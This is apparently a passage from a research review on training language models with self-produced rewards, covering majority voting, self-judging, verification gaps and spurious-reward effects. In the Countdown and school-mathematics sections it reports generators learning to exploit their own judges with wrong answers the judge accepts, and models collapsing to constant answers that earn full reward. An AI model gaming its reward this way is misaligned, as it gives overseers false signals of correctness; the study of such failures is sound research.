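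Shafayat and colleagues' third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they could identify without an answer key by choosing the questions with the strongest majorities. The model did not collapse in three passes. That was roughly 1,100 steps, about twice as many as SRT took to peak on the full set. But the proxy reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to learn, and they accept that the model could still collapse later.

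### Rephrased questions and a slow teacher

Zhang and colleagues' method, Co-rewarding, has two main versions. In the first, another model rewords each question without changing the answer. The majority answer to the reworded question becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and vice versa. A model that relies on superficial wording should then agree with itself less often. This version stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on an English subset of DAPO with 14,109 questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the DAPO questions changed less when reworded. A more basic weakness is that a model that answers 0 to every question will give the same answer to both wordings and still earn the full reward. The method also relies on outside help, since a larger model, Qwen3-32B, reworded the questions. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B instead, it produced usable rewrites of only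 27% of the questions.

In the second version, a slowly changing copy of the model, the teacher, votes on the pseudo-labels. After each step the training program updates the teacher's weights:

teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · current model

The value of α starts at 0.99 and rises towards 1, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. This version did not collapse on any of the training sets. Its labels became more accurate during training, while those of a frozen teacher did not. They therefore became more accurate than the starting model's votes, which a strict reading of Theorem 1 would rule out, though some of the improvement may again come from presentation. Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO scored 94% on GSM8K with the moving teacher, 88% with a frozen teacher and 87% with true answers. On harder competition problems, true answers still worked much better.

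The tests were too short to show that a slow teacher prevents collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained for 170 to 220 steps on MATH and 300 to 330 on DAPO, with 128 questions per step, or about three passes through each set. Ordinary majority voting collapsed within that many steps, so the teacher clearly helped. But with their schedule for α, about a fifth of the teacher's weights after 320 steps still come from the starting model, and three-quarters come from the teacher at the halfway point. So the teacher that produced the labels hardly changed in the second half of the run. If developers stretched the same schedule over several thousand steps, the teacher would follow the model much more closely and could learn its mistakes.

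### Three measures of bias

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) separates the errors in self-produced rewards into three measures. For each sampled answer, r is the reward used in training, r* is the reward it would get from an answer key, and r̃ is the reward it would get from the model's own samples.

- Reward noise is the average of |r − r*|.
- Self-feedback bias is 1 minus the average of |r − r̃|, so it equals 1 when the model's own samples fully determine the reward.
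- Symmetry bias is FN/FP − p/(1 − p), where FN is the total reward withheld from right answers, FP the total given to wrong ones, and p the share of answers that are right. A negative value means that the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first, eight answers are right and win the vote. On the second, nine samples give the same wrong answer and one is right. Majority voting makes no errors on the first question and gets all ten rewards wrong on the second, so the noise is 0.5. Self-feedback bias is 1, as it always is when a model votes alone. Symmetry bias is FN/FP − p/(1 − p), which is 1/9 − 9/11 ≈ −0.71. Tan and colleagues define symmetry bias for single questions, but majority voting can never make it negative on one question, so the lean towards wrong answers shows up only when errors are pooled across questions.

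Tan and colleagues tested which kind of bias does the most harm by training a small Qwen model on arithmetic with true rewards they had deliberately corrupted. More noise lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding rewards from right ones. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's own votes helped when the majority vote was right and hurt when it was wrong.

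Their remedy, RLER, trains two versions of the model on different questions, so that they make different mistakes, and pools their answers. The reward for an answer is

(1 − α) · (share of the pool that agrees) + α · (1 if it is the leading answer, otherwise 0)

where α is now the pair's confidence in the leading answer. If 60% of the pool gives the leading answer and α is 0.6, that answer earns 0.84, and a rival with 30% earns 0.12 instead of nothing. RLER also leaves some answers out of training when the pool disagrees, and at the end it merges the two models into one.

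The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on DAPO, as average percentages over six mathematics tests.

| Reward | A single answer is right | At least one of eight is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
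| The model's prompted verdicts | 13.4 | 22.5 |

RLER did nearly as well as training on true answers. Prompted verdicts did far worse than any agreement or confidence reward in the table and cut the model's accuracy roughly in half. The last column suggests that all the self-produced rewards, including RLER, worked largely by sharpening. They made a single answer more likely to be right but, unlike training on true answers, left the model less likely than before training to find the right answer in eight attempts.

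Pooling reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. On questions where the pair's leading answer was wrong, leaving out some answers lowered the noise from 65.5% to 50.5%, so about half of the reward was still misplaced. RLER also doesn't remove the incentive behind the collapse. If both models answer 1 to everything, the pool is unanimous, α is 1 and every answer gets the full reward. Two models trained on different questions are less likely to both start doing this, but the reward doesn't discourage it.

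Tan and colleagues report steady improvement from 8,000 to 1,024,000 training samples, with no collapse. If each of the 16 answers to a question counts as a sample, the larger figure is 64,000 questions, or nearly four passes through DAPO. The most stable majority-voting run by He and colleagues collapsed after about the same amount of training.

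## When does a model judge well enough to improve itself?

A model can become more accurate by training on its own verdicts only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Many models do, especially on puzzles and mathematics, where checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. They do so less reliably on factual questions, and in most experiments the advantage largely disappears after two or three rounds of training.

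### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage with the generation-verification gap, the accuracy gained by keeping only the answers the judge prefers, before any training. They write it as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

where f is the generator, g is the judge and J is average accuracy. The judge's score for an answer is û, and w turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The term f[w(û)] therefore stands for the generator's answers after the judge has filtered them. In a self-judging loop, f and g are the same model.

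Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 50 of them are right. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones. About 67% of the kept answers are right, compared with 50% of the original set, so the gap is 17 points. If the judge accepted 60% of both kinds, it would keep 30 of each and the gap would be zero.

In general, if A is the generator's accuracy, N the judge's false-negative rate and F its false-positive rate,

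gap = A·(1 − A)·(1 − N − F) / pass rate

The factor 1 − N − F is the difference between the two acceptance rates, 0.4 in the example. It is negative if the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The factor A·(1 − A) is zero if all the answers are right or all are wrong, since filtering then can't change the proportion that are right.

Song and colleagues give three conditions for improvement. The model's answers must vary in quality, the judge's scores must help identify the better ones, and training on the filtered answers must produce a model about as accurate as those answers. The gap is how much more accurate the filtered answers are than the model's original answers. If training loses at most ε of the filtered answers' accuracy, the model improves by at least the gap minus ε.

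A positive gap therefore doesn't guarantee improvement. In Zhou's experiment on school mathematics, the starting model had a gap of 7 points, but training on its own verdicts didn't raise its accuracy because the generator learned to exploit the judge.

The 7 points may also overstate how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, because they pool answers to many questions. Suppose a model gets one question right 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A judge that accepts every answer to the first question and none to the second raises the share of right answers from 50% to 90%, but it hasn't picked out the better answers to either question.

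### Larger models and newer models

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On mathematics, the models with the least pre-training, such as Llama 2 7B and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, had no positive gap under almost any judging method, even though they could solve some of the problems. The result depends partly on the method, since one method with a well-chosen cut-off gave the 0.5B Qwen2 model a gap of 3.4 points.

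Among larger models, the gap did not grow steadily with pre-training compute, partly because an accurate model leaves fewer mistakes to remove. Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the example above, the model gained 17 of a possible 50 points, so the relative gap is about a third. When models reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute. In tests with separate models as generator and judge, the gap grew with the judge's compute and shrank with the generator's, because stronger generators make subtler mistakes.

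The trend did not continue in newer reasoning models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks and measured how much more often accepted answers were right than the generator's answers overall. This gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged those of unrelated models. For Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, the gain from self-judging was minimal. More accurate models also tended to accept more of their own wrong answers.

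These models may gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A small gap therefore doesn't have to mean that a model judges poorly.

However, a model that gets better at solving problems does not necessarily get better at checking solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to solve problems did not improve their ability to verify their own solutions.

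### Why some answers are easier to check

Solving a sudoku may require trying many combinations of numbers, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeats in each row, column and block. Computer scientists expect that for many such problems, the work of finding a solution grows far faster than the work of checking one as the problem gets larger.

A model still has to be able to check its answers. Song and colleagues gave Qwen2 models 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The 72B model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers added 17 points, nearly tripling its accuracy. The 7B model solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but little checked sudoku.

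Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on logic puzzles and mathematics than on tasks that depend on knowledge. It also helped less on matrix multiplication, which they attributed to the lack of a shortcut for checking the product. There is a shortcut, which is to multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results, but a judge that instead repeats the whole multiplication has no advantage over the generator.

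A judge can have other advantages even without a shortcut. *VeriHarness* (2026), which studies long agent tasks, points out that several attempts at the same task reveal disagreements that a single attempt would not, and that a judge can focus entirely on one doubtful claim. The judge can also look up a source for that claim, but then the improvement comes partly from outside information.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

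Checking a fact may take the same knowledge as stating it. A model that can't name a novel's author may also fail to reject a plausible but wrong name. Song and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. Qwen2 models from 1.5B to 72B answered between 14% and 41% correctly, but their gaps were all below one point.

Other results suggest that a model can recognise some facts that it can't reliably recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could state them. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' recall collapsed, while their recognition declined more slowly. A gap between verifying and stating can therefore exist for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not often enough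 to recall.

Davidson and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If these rates applied to its own answers, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right, a gap of 37 points over its 50% accuracy. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers made up the incorrect scores, and a model is likely to find its own mistakes more plausible. This may also help explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap, since their models judged their own answers.

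When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to a question about an invented fact, the models began stating the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge like this would also accept outdated answers when facts change.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for factual knowledge that doesn't show up in a model's answers or verdicts. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was right. Across three open models, the classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the model's probabilities or verdicts did, by a relative 40% on average. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

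A self-judging loop can't easily use this knowledge. It can't reinforce an answer the model never samples, however well the model could judge it. The classifier also needed an outside reference, since it learned from answers already marked right or wrong.

Questions that invite misconceptions are even harder for models to judge. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models rate their own answers and measured the error rate among the highest-rated ones. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, narrowing the selection from the top 80% of answers to the top 50% reduced the error rate from 39% to 27% on science exam questions, but only from 49% to 43% on questions that invite misconceptions.

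### Why improvement stops

If a judge's errors were random, repeated filtering could keep raising accuracy for many rounds. In the example with 100 answers, the judge accepts right answers twice as often as wrong ones, so each round doubles the odds that an answer is right. If training reproduces the filtered answers exactly, accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89% over three rounds.

If the judge always makes the same mistakes, progress stops after one round. The judge will keep accepting the same 20 wrong answers and 40 right ones, so accuracy stays at 67% and the gap falls to zero. Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes.

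Song and colleagues tested repeated rounds of self-improvement on school mathematics with Qwen1.5 models of 7B to 72B. When the models reasoned before each verdict, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for large models as for small ones. When the 7B model judged without reasoning, the gap nearly vanished after one round. Some of the improvement in the first round came from the 7B and 14B models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from judging.

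The answers also became less varied. After several rounds, the 7B model was more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that it failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. The loss of variety makes the first of their three conditions harder to meet, since a judge can't choose a right answer that the generator has stopped producing.

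*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models wrote and judged solutions to puzzles with two or three people, and were then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. In a second version, the models revised the solutions they had rejected, and training favoured revisions that they then accepted. The table gives percentage accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people after one round of training.

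| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The 12B model did almost as well with its own verdicts and revisions as with true answers, while the 1B model barely improved. The figures for verdicts alone come from the best of four cut-offs for accepting an answer. With the other three, the 1B model ended up worse than it began.

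Further rounds helped the 4B model less and less. Its accuracy rose to 43.3% after a second round and 44.1% after a third. The last gain is doubtful, because the other three cut-offs tried in the third round all gave 42.6% or less, and without an answer key there would be no way to tell which to use. A round of training on true answers raised accuracy to about 53%, so the model could still learn, and the limit came from its verdicts. Training on the verdicts also left the chance of finding a right answer in 32 attempts largely unchanged, which suggests sharpening.

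The loop achieved less on more varied problems. After training on 20,000 mathematics and science prompts, many without checkable answers, the 4B model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 75.8% to 77.4%.

### The solver-verifier model

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with differential equations. They use uncertainty, the negative logarithm of an answer's probability, as an inverse measure of ability. U_s is the average uncertainty of the answers the model writes, and U_v that of the answers it selects from several attempts. With G = U_s − U_v as the gap and t as the number of training epochs, they assume

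dU_s/dt = −α·(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β·(kG − b)

where α, β, k and b are constants and α is larger than β, so that the generator improves faster than the judge. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k. The generator's uncertainty then follows

U_s(t) = U_s(0) − C·(1 − e^(−k(α−β)t))

C = α/(α − β) · (G(0) − b/k)

so its total improvement approaches C.

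This makes precise the claim that a loop has a ceiling. Take b = 0 for simplicity. If the judge never improves, β is zero and C equals the initial gap, so the generator ends at the judge's starting level. If the judge improves half as fast as the generator, C is twice the initial gap, so the generator ends above that level. In both cases, the starting values and the constants determine the ceiling. But the equations assume that the gap drives all improvement, so they aren't evidence that it does.

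They also imply that, with the judge's starting level fixed and β above zero, a generator that starts out worse ends up better, because the larger gap between generator and judge makes both improve more. This seems unlikely to hold for real models.

Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the uncertainty of Phi-4-mini, another small Microsoft model, over ten epochs of training, and the curves explained more than 90% of the variation. Over the same training, the model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% in competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% in school mathematics. But a good fit to uncertainty is little help in predicting where accuracy will stop rising. The method discards answers with low scores, selects the least uncertain of the rest and trains the model to produce it, so uncertainty should fall whether or not the selected answers are right.

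### Checking arithmetic in Countdown

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3 and 7, the player can reach 19 with 7 × 3 − 2. Four numbers can be arranged into as many as 7,680 expressions, but checking one takes only three operations and a check that it uses the right numbers.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. They tried four prompts for the judge. With the three less explicit prompts, the generator learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so the judge's reward diverged from actual correctness. With the most explicit prompt, performance improved by about 20%, similar to the improvement when a program checked the answers. The design of the loop still benefited from an outside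 check, because the researchers used a program to measure how often the judge accepted wrong answers and revised the prompt to reduce these errors.

Simonds and colleagues ran a similar loop on integration problems that the model wrote for itself. The model scored 43% on problems from a university integration contest, 8 points above the starting model, and then stopped improving. They think the frozen judge probably limited further gains, as the solver-verifier model would predict.

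He and colleagues repeated the Countdown experiment with the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, using 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for testing. Both models became more accurate when the reward was their own verdict than when it was average log-probability, a measure of confidence. The accuracy of the verdicts dipped around step 200, as the generator began to exploit the judge, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of answers that were actually correct rose throughout.

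The paper is ambiguous about how the reward was computed. He and colleagues say they used "the ground truth scoring function" for "reward score computation", which could mean that a program supplied the reward in every run. But they also describe the model's verdict as the proxy reward used in training, and they track how often the reward was correct. If the program had supplied every reward, all of them would have been correct. So the program most likely measured the results, and it supplied the reward only in the comparison run with true answers.

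The recovery is weaker evidence of good judging than it seems. A judge that accepts every answer is correct exactly as often as the generator, so its verdicts become more accurate whenever the generator improves. The 1.7B model was at most about 60% accurate by the end, so even such a judge could have been correct more than half the time. But it would have given training nothing to reinforce. Since true accuracy kept rising, the verdicts must still have favoured right answers to some extent.

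He and colleagues argue that external rewards stay reliable as the generator improves, and they count the reward in this experiment as external. A program that evaluates the expression would stay reliable in this way. In this experiment, however, the prompt supplied the rules, the numbers and the target, but the model did the arithmetic and decided whether to accept the answer. The reward was therefore not external, and the experiment is better described as a self-judging loop with unusually clear criteria.

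The loop does differ from one that rewards agreement or confidence. If the judge applies the rules correctly, a model that gives every puzzle the same answer earns no reward, because the numbers and targets change from puzzle to puzzle. But whether the judge applied the rules correctly depended on the wording of its prompt. The 1.7B base model improved with a prompt that set out the checks in detail and told it not to solve the puzzle itself, but not with a shorter prompt that listed much the same rules. A version trained to follow instructions improved with both prompts, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

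## Can wrong self-given labels still improve the model?

All questions update the same model parameters, so wrong pseudo-labels may do little harm if their errors push the model in unrelated directions and cancel out. Measurements support this for majority voting, at least early in training. However, errors that many questions share don't cancel, and the largest gains reported for majority voting come from a model that also improves when its rewards are random.

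### Beating the original vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on its own majority votes can do better than a majority vote among its original answers. This would be impossible if training only strengthened the leading answer to each question. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the questions in MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, with the model's majority votes as the only labels. Wilson and colleagues, who start from this result, report that the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 66.4% before training to 85.2% after, so the vote must have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 questions. Even a single answer from the trained model was right more often than the original vote.

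More votes would not have closed the gap. He and colleagues took 1,024 samples per question from the original model, and its vote was right 50.8% of the time, barely more than with 32 samples. A single answer from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time. (They label the test AIME 2024, but the scores after training are the ones that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, another American competition.)

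Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success to "lucky hits", where a wrong label still produces the correct reward. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label either, and so correctly got no reward. But the model was right only about 13% of the time, so a program that never gave a reward would have been correct for about 87% of the answers, nearly as many. And when the majority is wrong, only wrong answers are rewarded, so lucky hits can't explain how the right answer becomes more common.

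### How wrong labels cancel

Wilson and colleagues look for the explanation in the other questions in the batch. At each step, the training program computes a parameter change for every question in a batch and applies their sum. With 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. They estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of these.

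To find out when errors cancel, they compare the update from majority votes with the update that true labels would have produced from the same answers:

vote update = (1 − s) · true update + E

The shrinkage, s, is the share of the true update that the votes fail to deliver. E is the misdirection, the part at right angles to the true update. Moderate shrinkage acts like a smaller training step, but misdirection moves the model somewhere else. If R is the length of E divided by the length of the true update, then

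R² = ε·k² · (1 + (εB − 1)·ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)·ρ)

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the share with wrong labels, and k is the typical size of one question's error relative to one question's true contribution. The alignment ρₑ measures how much the errors from different questions point in the same direction, and ρ measures the same for the true contributions. An alignment of 0 means no common direction, and 1 means the errors or contributions are identical.

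The formula follows from how arrows add. A hundred arrows of length 1 have a combined length of about 10 if their directions are unrelated and 100 if they are parallel. Even a slight common direction therefore dominates the sum in a large enough batch. The table shows R when half the labels are wrong, k is 1 and ρ is 0.02.

| Questions in the batch | Errors unrelated (ρₑ = 0) | Errors as aligned as the true contributions (ρₑ = 0.02) |
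|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

If the errors are unrelated, misdirection shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, no matter how many labels are wrong. If the errors share a direction, a larger batch can only reduce misdirection to about ε·k·√(ρₑ/ρ), which is 0.5 in this example.

In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the true contributions had an alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 on questions where it was wrong. The errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as a random reward.

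### Measuring the direction

A cosine of 1 means that two updates point the same way. But even two updates from true labels don't reach 1 if they come from different questions. In the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, their cosine was between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. To correct for this, they divided the cosine between vote and true updates by the geometric mean of each method's agreement with itself. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives

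0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) ≈ 1.00

The corrected cosine was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all five models they tested, three from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.)

They then corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either by flipping some at random or by flipping the same share under a shared rule that rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the corrected cosine between each corrupted update and the uncorrupted one.

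| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping rewards with probability q multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2q, so flipping 30% of the rewards leaves 40% of the update's strength and doesn't change its direction. With the shared rule, the same share of errors turned the update slightly against the true one. Misdirection alone can't do this because it is at right angles to the true update, so the shared errors must also have shrunk the part of the update along the true direction by more than 100%, reversing it. The floor in the formula therefore understates the harm that shared errors can do.

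These flips affected individual answers, whereas a wrong pseudo-label affects every answer to a question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes two experiments closer to that case. Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards on only 30% of the questions. Zhu and colleagues used wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, as a self-judging loop would. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were, so self-made errors evidently don't cancel completely over a full training run.

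### Where true labels still win

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with majority votes as labels and once with true labels. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority-vote labels and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote had risen by only 2.6 points with majority-vote labels, compared with 9.9 with true labels. Training on majority votes therefore mostly sharpened the model, since it produced about 90% of the single-answer gain from true labels but only about a quarter of the gain in majority answers.

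The remaining improvement is still larger than the question-by-question account can explain. On the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of these, compared with about five expected from sampling noise alone. Only three of the other 68 went from right to wrong. But the 2.6-point rise on the whole test is far smaller than the 19-point rise that prompted the theory.

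Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap with true labels, so noise within a batch does not explain the remaining gap. Errors that build up across steps may explain part of it. The errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, enough to accumulate slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues measured this over nine steps of a 26-step run. Majority voting usually collapses after hundreds of steps, so their measurements cover only the period in which it is known to work.

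A high cosine at the start is also easy to achieve. A reward for matching one randomly chosen sample had a corrected cosine of 0.96 with the true update. Self-certainty, adjusted for answer length, reached 0.97 on the same model, although training on self-certainty often ends in collapse. One likely reason for these high cosines is that Qwen3-4B-Base at first gave no readable final answer in about a third of its samples. Majority votes and true labels both give such samples no reward, so both teach the model to finish its answers, whether or not the answers are right. Measuring the cosine for a reward that accepts any finished answer would show how much of the agreement comes from learning to finish.

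Average accuracy can also hide losses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi include, training on self-generated rewards maintained or raised average accuracy, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

### Training on a few dozen questions

He et al. found that majority voting is safest on very small sets of questions. They drew sets of 32 to 16,384 questions from DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 questions held across all three random seeds tested.

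They then chose 32 questions on which the model was confidently wrong, meaning that the winning answer in a vote of 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the samples. In a few early steps, one or two of the votes were right, and after 100 steps none were. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 and did not collapse.

He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises answers to a few questions without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 questions, its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 questions. A simpler reason may be that the training signal runs out. It comes from split votes, which disappear quickly with 32 questions but keep appearing with a large set.

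Neither explanation accounts for the gains on other questions. Cancellation can't fully account for them either, because 32 questions are too few. In the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the common direction outweighed the question-specific part only in batches of more than about 37 to 66 questions. The same 32 wrong labels also recurred at every step, and Wilson and colleagues expect such repeated errors to accumulate.

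He et al. also used a confidence reward to train the model on one question at a time, choosing six questions on which the highest-scoring sample was usually wrong. Each time, the model's answers to the same two other questions changed from wrong to right. But those answers had also become right when the model trained on the two questions directly. The model was probably already close to the right answer on both, so almost any sharpening might have been enough.

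### Pseudo-labels before language models

Wei and colleagues studied the same problem in image classifiers in 2020 and proved that a classifier trained on pseudo-labels can become more accurate than the labels themselves. Training must also push the classifier to give similar examples the same label. Any small group of mislabelled examples must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and neighbours must rarely belong to different classes.

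Suppose a classifier misreads 10% of handwritten sevens and is then trained on its own labels. If the mistakes are scattered, most sevens that resemble a misread one have the right label, and a classifier that treats similar images alike will correct the mistake. If the classifier misreads every seven with a crossbar as a four, the images most similar to each misread seven are also mislabelled, and training will preserve the error.

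Arazo and colleagues studied the second kind of outcome in the same year and called it confirmation bias. A network fits its own wrong pseudo-labels, becomes more confident in them and then produces more of them. They reduced the problem by blending pairs of images and by including some human-labelled examples in every batch, which provided a reference outside the network's own predictions.

Researchers can create neighbours of an image by cropping or rotating it, but it is much less clear which mathematics questions are neighbours. The alignments that Wilson and colleagues measured reflect a similar kind of closeness, since two questions with closely aligned contributions change the model in much the same way.

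### Gains from random rewards

A model trained on wrong labels may improve for reasons unrelated to the labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some deliberately useless. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority votes | 27.1 |
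| Majority votes, only on questions where they are wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss for each answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training on wrong majority labels worked almost as well as training on right ones, but it beat training on a coin toss by less than three points. After coin-toss training, the model scored 70.8% with a single answer, above the 66.4% that the original model scored by voting in the TTRL experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and sampling settings, but it suggests that this model can beat its own original vote without learning anything from its labels.

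Part of the gain comes from how the model is prompted. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the standard chat format lowers the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only returns it to the accuracy it had without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team behind the coin-toss experiment, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from an irrelevant prompt alone. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

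The TTRL results show signs of the same effect. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36% of the medium-difficulty ones. Mathematical ability can't easily explain why it did worse on the easier problems. Training cut its average answer to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624, so it may mainly have learned to end its answers sooner.

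Another part of the gain comes from the model's habit of writing Python code, which it can't run, while it reasons. Shao and colleagues found code in 65% of answers before training and about 90% after, even when the rewards were useless. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. If those two rates stayed the same, the extra code would raise accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, which is a little over a third of the gain from coin tosses.

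Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, a rule in the training method that limits how far each update can move a probability. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* gives this explanation. When rewards are random, clipping on average pulls a token's probability back once it has moved more than 20% from its earlier value. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token starts with a probability of 0.85. If it falls below 0.68, clipping pulls it back up. Clipping never pulls it down, because the upper limit is 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, which sharpens the model even though nothing has judged its answers.

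### Questions the model has seen before

Wu and colleagues argue that the main cause is memorization. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and correctly answered 53.6% of them without seeing the rest. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 3.8% of the questions. On a test published after the Qwen model, neither model completed any.

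They then trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it can't have seen. True rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards and wrong majority labels had little or no reliable benefit, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined it. The comparison was not quite even, because the true reward gave partial credit for close answers and the others were all-or-nothing. The majority-label test also used only wrong labels, so it doesn't show how ordinary majority voting, which mixes right and wrong labels, would do on new questions.

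*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers in the model's internal layers. But it treats every question whose answer changes from wrong to right during training as one the model had already seen, so it assumes much of what it sets out to show.

Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's answers are, and describes its training data as uncontaminated. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that useless rewards also helped a Llama model, which almost never reasons in code, on two types of task. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

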